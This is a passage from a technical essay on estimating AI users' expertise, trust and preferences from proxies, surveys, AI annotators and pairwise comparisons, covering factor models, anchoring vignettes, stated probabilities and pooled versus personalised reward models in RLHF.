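with the same exponent s for skill and practice. Suppose the test score equals the logarithm of skill, plus error. Reporting the score in months instead of years multiplies it by 12. If the analyst still sets the loading to 1, "skill" in the model becomes the original skill to the twelfth power, while practice stays as it was. The two terms would now need different exponents, which the equation does not allow. The estimates are therefore biased, and Freyberger shows that a mere change of units can alter the apparent effect of investment and lead to poor advice about when to invest. He recommends quantities that do not depend on the unit, such as how far someone in the lowest 10% would rise in the ranking under a given plan.

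### AI annotators

A developer could get extra proxies cheaply by having several language models read a user's conversations and label the user a novice or a specialist. Errors in these labels cannot be the simple kind that causes attenuation, which is unrelated to the user's true expertise, because a specialist can only be rated too low and a novice only too high. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, warn more generally that AI systems' errors are unlikely to be of the simple kind and can bias later estimates.

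In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) treat three or more AI annotators as imperfect measures of an unobserved true label. They use Kruskal's theorem to estimate how often each annotator is wrong, then use those error rates to correct the later analysis. In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 1.8% of the time with a majority vote of three annotators, and 94.8% of the time with their method. However, the simulation was set up so that the annotators' errors were independent.

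Their test on real data is more informative. They used labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 for 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate how accusing prefecture officials of wrongdoing affected whether a complaint was reported upwards. Experts' labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. Labels from a single model gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39, so labelling error sometimes enlarged the effect and sometimes shrank it. The combined method gave −0.84 without any expert labels. Its intervals contained the experts' figure in 86% of resamples, which is short of 95% but much better than the 15% to 57% for single models.

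With three yes-or-no annotators, the model has seven unknowns for seven independent frequencies, so it fits whether or not the errors are independent. The same is true of the factor model with three proxies. With four annotators, there are six restrictions to test. Egami and Shin recommend annotators that are likely to err for different reasons, such as models from different families. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could form one group and share any amount of error, as long as errors in different groups are independent.

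There are good reasons to doubt that they will be. For an average of n judges whose errors all have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent judges, and adding more such judges can never raise that number above 2. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when judges share a hidden influence, a method that assumes independence can remain worse than the best method however many judges vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures this dependence, mainly in a set of ten judges built from five small models. Its methods for choosing judges need about 100 trusted labels, and its estimates of dependence may not transfer to other judges or tasks.

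Egami and Shin allow for shared errors that come from observed features of the text, such as its length or difficulty. This is of limited help for user models, because the annotators know the user only through the conversation. Once the analysis accounts for everything in the conversation, their labels add no information about her. If it accounts for less, the annotators may all react to whatever it leaves out. For example, a novice who writes fluently and uses technical terms could look like a specialist to every model. The latent variable identified from their labels would then be how expert people sound. Adding a skills test, which does not depend on the conversation, would probably help more than adding a fourth model.

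*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows any dependence between annotators and relies on outside calibration. Suppose a panel labels 40% of users as specialists, and a validation study found that the panel correctly labels at least 90% of specialists and at least 80% of non-specialists. The true share of specialists must lie between 25% and 44%, even if all the annotators make the same mistakes. This assumes that the panel is as accurate for these users as it was in the validation study.

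### Judging a proposed set of proxies

A developer can put these questions to a set of proxies before collecting any data:

1. For each pair of proxies, what could push both in the same direction among equally expert users? Confidence, effort on the day and a shared transcript are common answers. If one of them seems likely, replace a proxy or measure the shared cause.
2. Does each component have a proxy that the other components leave alone, and would someone who knows the proxy well agree?
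3. Are there enough proxies to identify the model, and at least one more to test it? A test that finds nothing wrong in a small sample is weak evidence.
4. Does each proxy still vary among the users whom the decision concerns? A test that separates novices from specialists may not separate one specialist from another.
5. Would the decision change if the developer rescaled the latent variable? If so, restate the question in terms of ranks or of outcomes such as minutes lost.
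6. How large a shared error would reverse the decision? In the example with the test and the self-rating, one that raised a single correlation by 0.10 moved a user's estimated expertise by 0.4 standard deviations.
7. What should the finished measure predict, and what should it be distinct from? Dell and Rambachan recommend checking both. A measure of expertise should predict whether users spot planted errors without help, and should not merely reproduce their confidence.
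8. Can the developer obtain a trusted measure for even a small random sample of users? With known sampling probabilities, Egami and Shin can use such a sample to correct the estimates without assuming independent errors at all.

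## Using survey answers as evidence

A developer can add a question to an assistant in an afternoon, so survey answers are usually the easiest proxies to collect. How much an answer reveals depends on what the user has to know to give it. A user only has to report her opinion to say how likely she thinks an error is, but she also has to judge herself accurately to say how skilled she is.

### Self-rated and tested expertise

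Much of the recent evidence concerns knowledge of AI itself. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their own AI literacy and also took a test of it. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131, and the pooled correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16). All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, so Verí does not offer the result as an estimate for people in general. In the study of 514 people, scores on two different tests were much more closely related, with a correlation of 0.58.

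Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, used a different questionnaire and test with 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The 12 correlations between four self-rated abilities and three tested ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Random error in both measures lowers such correlations, but correcting for the reported reliabilities would raise the highest to at most about 0.35. Self-ratings of other abilities do not seem much better. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, found an average correlation of about 0.29 with performance across many fields, so self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in performance.

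To find out whether people overrate themselves, researchers have to measure self-ratings and test scores in the same unit and compare the averages, which a correlation ignores. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 reasoning questions from the US law school admission test using ChatGPT, then estimate how many they had answered correctly. The average estimate was 16.5, and the average score was 13.0. Participants also thought they would have solved 11.6 questions without ChatGPT, whereas a separate sample of 3,543 people who worked without it averaged 9.5. In a second study, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid for accurate estimates and found the same pattern.

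The gap of 3.5 questions depends on the assistant as well as the people. The model behind ChatGPT averaged 13.7 on its own, close to the participants' score, so many of them may have been overrating ChatGPT. If it had solved nearly every question, the same estimate of 16.5 might have been too low. *The LLM Fallacy*, by Kim, Yu and Yi, proposes that people also take AI-assisted results as proof of their own competence. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but if it is right, a user's self-rating could rise just because her assistant improved.

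Questions about the specific skills a task needs may work better than general ones. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals spent 30 minutes on a data-science hiring task with an AI agent. The researchers scored how well 18 of them understood their own solutions, for example whether they could say which variables their model used. Those who had rated themselves more expert averaged 51%, and the others averaged 22%. But three of the eight self-rated experts scored zero, and the low scorers among them had left most of the work to the agent. The score therefore reflects how people worked as well as what they knew. With so few participants, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), by contrast, students' self-reports predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model in a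 science task nor how well they did.

The difference between a user's self-rating and their test score is a poor measure of overconfidence because it correlates automatically with the test score. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of Canadian adults' skills, avoids using it for this reason. Suppose both measures have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is 0.1. People who score one standard deviation below average on the test rate themselves only 0.1 below average, so they seem to overrate themselves by 0.9, and people who score one above seem to underrate themselves by as much. This pattern would appear even if everyone had filled in the self-rating almost at random, so it needn't reflect the psychology of novices. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the groups that Zhang and colleagues found, which include 43 teachers who seemed to overestimate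 themselves and 59 who seemed to underestimate themselves.

### Trust and workload

Trust questionnaires often measure belief and stakes together. The four trust questions in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* cover trust in the AI's work and comfort with delegating tasks to it, including high-stakes ones. In the accept-or-check example, comfort with delegating would depend on the product pL, so users A and B might well give the same answer. Participants with higher trust scores were more confident in their results (rank correlation 0.68), but graders did not rate their work more highly. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task.

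Trust doesn't reliably indicate expertise or its absence, either. In the same study, trust and self-rated expertise had a correlation of 0.51. But Verí describes a study of 800 Israeli adults in which people who scored higher on a test of how to evaluate knowledge about AI trusted generative AI less. The results may differ because the self-rated score counts frequent work with AI as expertise, and people who trust AI probably use it more.

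Workload questionnaires such as NASA's Task Load Index ask people how demanding, hurried or frustrating a task was. A high rating may come from a hard task, a tired user or a user who lacks the background, and an assistant should respond differently to each. People also usually give the rating after the task, too late for the assistant to help. Waiting for users to ask for help also works poorly. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used optional clarifications. It also warns that hard questions can tire people and make their later answers worse.

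Liu and colleagues used skin conductance and mouse movements to try to detect when respondents were struggling, then offered them explanations written by a language model. Among 32 people, well-timed help raised accuracy on knowledge questions from 41% to 62%. This help is useful if the aim is a well-informed answer, but a developer who wants to measure expertise would have to leave it out, because answers given with help would not show what users know on their own.

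### What people can report about their own minds

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements and give plausible explanations instead. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when the experimenters suggested it.

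The shoppers could presumably report which pair they preferred, even though they were wrong about why. For a user model, this suggests asking users "How likely is this answer to be wrong?" rather than "Do long answers make you trust the assistant more?" The developer can then measure the effect of length by varying the length of the answers and comparing the users' estimates.

Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' rankings. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Similarly, a lawyer who has to explain why she trusts a summary may come to trust it more or less.

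van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, go further and model trust as having no definite value until someone asks about it. Their 34 participants judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, saw what they took to be an AI's verdict, and rated its reliability after every 28 faces. The model fitted the ratings reasonably well, but van der Meer and colleagues call the assumption that asking fixes the state debatable. Since everyone answered the question after every block, the experiment cannot show whether asking made a difference. A developer could test this by asking only a random half of users and comparing how often the two halves check answers afterwards.

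### Stated values

The best-known values questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes different people in a sentence or two each, such as someone who thinks it is important to live in secure surroundings, and respondents say how much each person is like them. Their answers give scores for ten broad values, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. Milton Rokeach's older Value Survey has people rank 18 goals and 18 ways of behaving.

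These scores predict some behaviour better than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared them with how often people acted in ways that express each value. The relation was strong for tradition and stimulation but only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest social pressure may explain the difference, since people who care little about benevolence still have to behave helpfully. Even an accurate security score would not give the loss L in the accept-or-check example, because a cautious person may have nothing at stake in a particular memo. Asking what would happen if the memo were wrong is a more direct way to learn L.

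### PRISM

The PRISM dataset links what people say they want from language models to how they rate them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and collected the data in two stages:

1. In a survey, participants gave their demographics, described their values, and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. They also used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how important it was that a model be factual, creative, in line with their values, and so on.
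2. Most then held six conversations. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards they said how much factors such as good writing had mattered to their choice of the best reply.

This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies. Nearly everyone called factuality, fluency and helpfulness important, with averages between 86 and 89, so these answers do little to distinguish users. Opinions varied far more on whether a model should reflect the user's values (mean 54, standard deviation 26). The importance people gave a quality in the survey was only weakly correlated with how much they said it had mattered in a conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models, the conversations or the design of the task may have obscured the relation. For example, if all four replies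 are factual, someone who cares about facts will choose between them on other grounds.

It is harder to say how much of the variation in ratings the profiles explain. Kirk and colleagues found that the length and format of replies, together with refusals to answer, explained 6% of the variation in scores, but this figure doesn't measure the participants' influence. They left separating the effects of the participant, the model and the conversation to future work.

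A later experiment provides indirect evidence. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants after two years for blind conversations with four versions of a language model:

| Version | What it used |
|---|---|
| Generic | No PRISM data |
| Pooled | Training on all participants' ratings together |
| Individual | The same kind of training, plus a representation of each participant learned from their own ratings |
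| Prompted | A written description of the participant |

People preferred the pooled and individual versions to the other two, but the individual version was only slightly better than the pooled one. The written description contained only demographics for some participants and added a summary of stated preferences and earlier conversations for others, but the addition made very little difference. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's PRISM profile. It roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions, but it matched individual judgements far less well than people matched their own.

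As these methods used them, the profiles explained little of how one person's ratings differ from another's. Better methods might get more out of the same profiles. However, *Drift* (2025) points out that a PRISM profile is not guaranteed to match the preferences a participant acted on when rating, and that each participant gave too few ratings to build a trustworthy model of that person alone. Asking people for their preferences still has the advantage that participants in *PRISM-X* viewed it more favourably than inferring preferences from demographics or chat history.

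### Equal users, different answers

A question has *measurement invariance* if people with the same latent state answer it the same way, whatever group or time they belong to. It often fails because of a *response style*, a habit of using the scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people agree with most statements, and others prefer the ends of the scale or the middle. A survey can reveal a habit of agreeing by including pairs of opposite statements, since a person who agrees with both is probably not reporting an opinion. Zhang and colleagues' self-report scale had only one negatively worded item, so teachers who tend to agree may have rated themselves higher. A response style affects every answer a person gives, so it also contributes to the shared error that distorted the loadings in the factor model.

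Schwartz recommended subtracting each person's average answer from their scores, which leaves only the relative importance of their values. This removes a tendency to rate everything highly, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. Rokeach's rankings have the same limitation. An assistant deciding how carefully to check a memo may need to know how much the user cares overall.

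People also compare themselves with different reference groups. Suppose that users in two groups rate their expertise on a scale from 1 to 5, and that their answers follow

answer = τ + 0.5θ + error,

where θ is expertise and τ is how people with θ = 0 rate themselves. Novices average θ = 0 and have τ = 3.6. Specialists average θ = 1 but compare themselves with other specialists, so their τ is 3.0. The novices' average answer is 3.6 and the specialists' is 3.5, which makes the novices look more expert.

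To test for this, an analyst fits a factor model to both groups and checks whether each question has the same loading and τ in each. If τ has shifted for only one of five questions, the shift is detectable because users who answer the other four similarly will answer that one differently depending on their group. But if every τ has shifted in proportion to its loading, a model with no shift fits just as well, and it puts the specialists' average θ at −0.2 instead of 1. The test therefore cannot distinguish a difference in standards that affects every question in this way from a difference in expertise. Researchers often do not run the test. According to Verí, a 2024 review of 16 AI-literacy scales found that nobody had examined whether any of them worked the same way across cultures.

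### Scales that can be stretched

Even when everyone uses a scale in the same way, its numbers are only labels for an order. On a three-point trust scale, nothing says that the step from "medium" to "high" is as large as the step from "low" to "medium". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed how much can depend on such choices. Suppose two groups answer as follows:

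| | Low | Medium | High | Mean, scored 1, 2, 3 | Mean, scored 1, 2, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Specialists | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.20 | 1.95 |

Both scorings keep the three answers in the same order, but specialists appear to trust the assistant more under one and less under the other. The result reverses when the gap between the top two scores is less than two-thirds of the gap between the bottom two. Collecting more answers would not settle which scoring is right.

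If the specialists had fewer "low" answers as well as more "high" ones, no rescoring of the three answers could reverse the ranking. But Bond and Lang's argument also applies to the continuous feeling behind the answers, θ, which analysts often assume is normally distributed in each group. Suppose θ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for specialists, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for novices. On the scale e^θ, which puts everyone in the same order, novices have the higher average, at e^2 = 7.4 compared with e^1.5 = 4.5 for specialists. Under normality, some rescaling of this kind reverses the means whenever the two groups' standard deviations differ.

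A developer can avoid the problem by comparing shares of users instead of means. Half of the specialists and a fifth of the novices report high trust, regardless of how the answers are scored. These shares are enough for a decision that concerns only highly trusting users.

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a way to correct for differences in how people use a scale. It involves asking them to rate descriptions of imaginary people as well as themselves. For expertise in data analysis, the steps would be:

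1. The user rates her own skill from 1 to 5.
2. She rates two imaginary people on the same scale. Ana can run an analysis that someone else wrote but can't tell when the result is wrong. Ben can find the mistakes in a colleague's analysis.
3. The developer discards the numbers and records only where she placed herself: below Ana (1), level with Ana (2), between the two (3), level with Ben (4) or above Ben (5).

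| | Own rating | Ana | Ben | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User E | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| User F | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

User E gives herself the higher rating, but F has stricter standards and ranks higher once the developer adjusts for those standards. King and colleagues found a similar reversal between countries. Chinese respondents reported having more say in their government than Mexican respondents did, but adjusting the answers using vignettes reversed the order.

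The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a person applies the same standards to herself as to the people in the vignettes. It fails for a modest user who is stricter with herself. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of skill. It fails if a novice thinks Ben corrects typing errors while a specialist thinks he spots flawed statistics. If some users rank Ben below Ana, that suggests this assumption has failed, but users who all rank the two correctly may still understand Ben differently. When someone rates Ana and Ben equally or in the wrong order, her position may be a range instead of a single number.

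Vignettes correct for differences in how people use the scale, but not for people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. If user F believes that she finds more mistakes than Ben, she ends up in position 5 whether or not she can find any. The positions are also still only ranks, with no unit of distance between them, so averaging them would bring back Bond and Lang's problem.

### Asking for probabilities

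Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that economists should ask people for their beliefs as probabilities instead of assuming what they believe. This provides what the choices in the accept-or-check example lacked. A developer would proceed in three steps:

1. Before changing anything, ask the user how many of 100 answers like this one she expects to contain a serious error. User A says 2 and user B says 20.
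2. Vary the cost of checking to find pL, which is 1 for both users.
3. Divide pL by the stated belief. A's loss is 1/0.02 = 50, and B's is 1/0.20 = 5.

A percentage has a fixed meaning that "fairly likely" lacks, so differences in how people use a scale matter less. The users' estimates also don't have to be accurate, because the calculation depends only on the beliefs they acted on. It still works if the true error rate is 10% and both users are mistaken. A self-report can therefore be good evidence of what a user believes even if it would be poor evidence of their expertise.

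Small errors in a stated probability can still produce large errors in the estimated loss. If A rounds 2% up to 5%, the estimate of her loss drops from 50 to 20. Some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea, and if A did this, the estimate would drop to 2. A developer can allow for rounding by recording a range. If A's belief could be from 1% to 5%, her loss is between 20 and 100, which may be precise enough for the decision at hand.

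A user may also state one probability and act on another, like the version of A who believed 2% but decided as if it were 6%. She then switches at a checking cost of 3, and dividing that by her stated 2% gives a loss of 150, three times the true one. To detect this, the developer can tell A the true error rate of 10% and see where she switches next. The estimated loss of 150 implies a switch at 15, but she will switch at 5 if she believes the new figure and weights it correctly.

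## Using ratings and comparisons as evidence

Developers collect ratings and comparisons mainly to train their assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an assistant's outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and further training adjusts the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The feedback is also evidence about the people who gave it.

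According to *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), comparisons are easier for users to give than ratings and more consistent, since they avoid differences in how people use a scale. However, a single comparison does not show how much better one answer is than the other.

### The rationality parameter

The standard model of such choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If u(X) is the value of answer X to the user, the probability that she chooses X over Y is

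1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(X) − u(Y)))).

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the user chooses the answer she values more. It is the inverse of λ, the randomness in the two students' choices between solving a problem and asking for the solution.

The probability depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so a user with twice another user's β and half the difference would make each choice with the same probability. As with the students' rewards, the zero point is arbitrary. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that values are comparable only between items that similar comparisons connect. If people compare poems only with other poems, the data cannot show how much they value a poem relative to a piece of code.

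If β is the same for every pair, the data still determine relative differences in value. If a user chooses X over Y 60% of the time and X over a third answer 80% of the time, the second difference is 3.4 times as large as the first. But some pairs are harder to compare than others, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that two-way choices cannot uniquely determine this difficulty without further assumptions. The choices do sometimes reveal which pair is harder. Suppose people choose a summary over a list 80% of the time, the summary over a diagram 70% of the time, and the list over the diagram 60% of the time. The summary is then worth most and the diagram least, so those two differ most in value. Since people choose less consistently between the summary and the diagram than between the summary and the list, they must find the summary and the diagram harder to compare.

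### A 60 to 40 split

Let 60% of users choose answer X and 40% choose answer Y, with each user asked once. If we measure value in minutes of the user's time, at least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Example | What the assistant should do | Same choice when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large difference, judged unreliably | X is worth 4 minutes more to everyone, β = 0.1 | Give everyone X, even if it takes a minute longer to produce | 52% |
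| A small difference, judged reliably | X is worth 0.1 minutes more to everyone, β = 4 | Give whichever answer is quicker to produce | 52% |
| Two groups with opposite fixed preferences | 60% always want X and 40% always want Y | Find out which group each user belongs to | 100% |

The last column shows why it helps to ask each person the same question again. If everyone chooses X with probability 0.6, independently each time, the chance that a person's two choices match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If preferences are fixed, everyone repeats their choice, so the chance is 1.

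Real results will probably fall in between. The agreement rate is 52% plus twice the variance of users' individual probabilities of choosing X. An agreement rate of 70% therefore means a variance of 0.09, which could come from two equal groups who choose X 90% and 30% of the time, or from a population in which three in eight users have fixed preferences (split 60 to 40) and everyone else chooses X 60% of the time. A third round would help a little, because 38% of users would choose X all three times in the first population and 36% in the second. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) finds that, in a model with distinct types of people, an analyst can use choices on several occasions to identify how each type randomises. The repeated choices work much like the three independent proxies of a measurement model.

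A user's repeated answers to the same comparison have to be independent. If she remembers her first choice, she may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make noise look like a fixed preference. A developer can hide the repeated pair among new ones or wait a few weeks before showing it again, but the user's circumstances may have changed by then.

Another explanation is that many users have no preference. If 20% prefer X and the other 80% choose at random because the form requires a choice, the split is again 60 to 40, and 60% of users would make the same choice if asked again. The figures would be the same if half of the users chose X 80% of the time and the other half chose it 40% of the time. A "no preference" button might distinguish these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines which of these distinctions anonymous two-way comparisons can support, and proves that such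 comparisons are not enough for decisions that depend on what a disagreement means. The paper does not treat every lasting disagreement as a difference in values that deserves respect.

### Poor expertise or unusual values

Suppose that answer X is correct but dull, and answer Y is a pleasure to read but contains a subtle error. Some users who always choose Y may not notice the error, while others may notice it and still prefer Y, perhaps because they only want a rough idea of the subject. An assistant should warn the first group about the error and can leave the second alone, but it can't distinguish them from this choice, however many times they repeat it.

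Items with known answers can help. The developer prepares pairs of answers that are identical except for an error planted in one of them, and asks users to pick the correct one. If a user notices the error with probability d and otherwise guesses, she is right with probability

d + (1 − d)/2.

A user who is right 95% of the time notices 90% of the errors, so if she keeps choosing Y, it is probably because she likes it. A user who is right 55% of the time notices only 10% of them, so her choice of Y is weak evidence of whether she cares about accuracy.

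Known answers can also separate β from the difference in value. If the developer knows that one answer would save every user one minute, users with β = 4 will choose it 98% of the time and those with β = 0.1 only 52% of the time. Dividing the product from the original comparison by β then gives a difference of 0.1 minutes if β = 4, or 4 minutes if β = 0.1. This assumes that β is the same for test pairs as for ordinary ones, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and people told to look for errors may look harder than usual.

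The method also needs outputs whose quality someone can establish. It would not work for matters of taste, such as whether a poem should rhyme, because there is no correct answer to plant an error in. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly assumes that the quality of a model's outputs is knowable in theory, even if raters who know less than the model cannot see it. It proposes giving more weight to raters' more confident judgements. Known answers would be a useful check on this, because the extra weight would make confident mistakes more damaging.

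### What pooling does

Most reward models learn one value for each answer from everyone's comparisons combined, without trying to separate the raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, what instructions they followed and any random lapses in their judgement.

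Their example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 20, the average user gains 3.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

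Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is each answer's average probability of beating the others. This rule can overturn a majority. For example, if 60% of users rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, the model ranks Y above X even though most users prefer X.

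| Answer | Chosen over X | Chosen over Y | Chosen over Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks Y first, although 60% of users prefer X to Y and nobody's favourite is Z. Without Z in the data, X would have come first. Users can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If those who favour X claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate against the other two would fall to 40% and X would come first.

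Pooling ranks answers by average value in some cases. It does so, for example, when individual deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each, roughly as if hidden context were ordinary noise. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because income affects opinions about the grant much more than opinions about other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons. If the 20% of students gained only 2 from the grant information, the average user would lose 0.4 by reading it, but the comparisons would be the same.

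Their own method estimates a distribution of values for each answer. Wider distributions suggest that hidden context matters more. They measure this with r², the share of variation in value that the answers account for. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together.

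The mixture also affected how reward models scored harmful responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into a harmful response. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. Scoring each response by the low end of its estimated distribution of scores cut this to 13%, with only a slight loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

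A low r² therefore gives a developer a reason to look for something unrecorded. They can't tell from r² alone whether the cause is groups with different values or careless raters, since both count as hidden context.

### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) attribute the bias from pooling to how the usual method weights users. Under certain assumptions about the pairs, the method learns a weighted average of users' values. Each user's weight is p(1 − p) averaged over the pairs, where p is her probability of choosing a given answer. A user who chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, while one who has a 99% chance of choosing a particular answer in each pair has a weight of about 0.01. The method therefore gives the least weight to the users with the strongest or best-informed opinions.

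Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes how training scores the reward model. The usual method scores the model on how well it predicts the probability of each choice. The sign estimator scores it only on whether it gives the higher reward to the answer the user chose, so training favors a model that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible. In the example with three answers, that model ranks X first.

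Aouad and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the average values if individual deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. They tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the population fell from 12% to 8%.

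The sign estimator does not help when a minority has much more at stake. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of users gain a little from an option and 30% lose a great deal. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, the average is a loss of 2.3. Users choose the option 51% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, so the usual method favours it. The sign estimator also favours it, because most users do and the values are far from symmetric. Even when the sign estimator works, it gives only the population's order of preference, which does not show what a particular user prefers or how much anyone cares.

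### A latent variable for each user

If a developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, a reward model can learn from them what that person is like. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, reads several of one user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z, that represents the user.
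2. The reward model receives z along with each answer and predicts which answer this user will choose.
3. Training adjusts both networks together so that the predictions improve, with a penalty that keeps z from drifting too far from a standard distribution.

For a new user, the system can choose the comparisons that would reveal most about z. In simulated robot tasks, choosing them this way halved the number of questions needed for the same performance. A language dataset had two kinds of user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones. On this dataset, a pooled reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices correctly, and the personalised one predicted 75%. With four kinds of user, the pooled model predicted 53% and the personalised one 61%.

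These users were simulated, and Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so the gains are probably larger than they would be with real users. In the PRISM-X experiment with real people, training on individual ratings did only slightly better than pooling them. One reason may be that a few comparisons do not reveal much about a real person. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by giving z less influence when a user's preferences are uncertain.

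Training rewards only accurate predictions of a user's choices, so z will contain whatever predicts them, whether or not it reflects the user's values. Users who never notice errors and users who don't mind them would get much the same z. z also doesn't show how much a user cares compared with other users, because each user's comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scales varied widely between users, which made later training harder. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would choose that answer over other answers. This puts every user on a scale from 0 to 1, but the shared scale is only a convention, so a user with a job at stake and a user with a mild preference can end up with identical scores.

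When privacy prevents a developer from tracking individual people, the developer can ask them to choose the best of three answers instead of the better of two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) models values that vary across the population and may be correlated, so that people who like one answer also tend to like another. In this model, best-of-three choices are enough to recover the averages and correlations of these values, but choices between two answers are not. The estimates describe the population and do not identify which users like which answers.

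### Users who write their own questions

In the examples so far, everyone compares the same answers, but in practice users often judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to analyse the consequences. They imagine a population of medical experts and laypeople. The experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on these data might learn that jargon is good in answers about niche topics, which would be wrong for a patient who has just received a rare diagnosis. Expertise here is a confounder, meaning that it affects both which answers people see and which they prefer.

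Besides recording each user's expertise, the data must satisfy *overlap*, which means that every kind of user must have some chance of judging every relevant combination of prompt and answers. If no layperson ever asks about a rare disease, the data cannot show what laypeople would want to read about it, however many comparisons there are. Since no dataset contains every possible text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require overlap only for the features of the texts that influence preferences, such as topic, length and accuracy.

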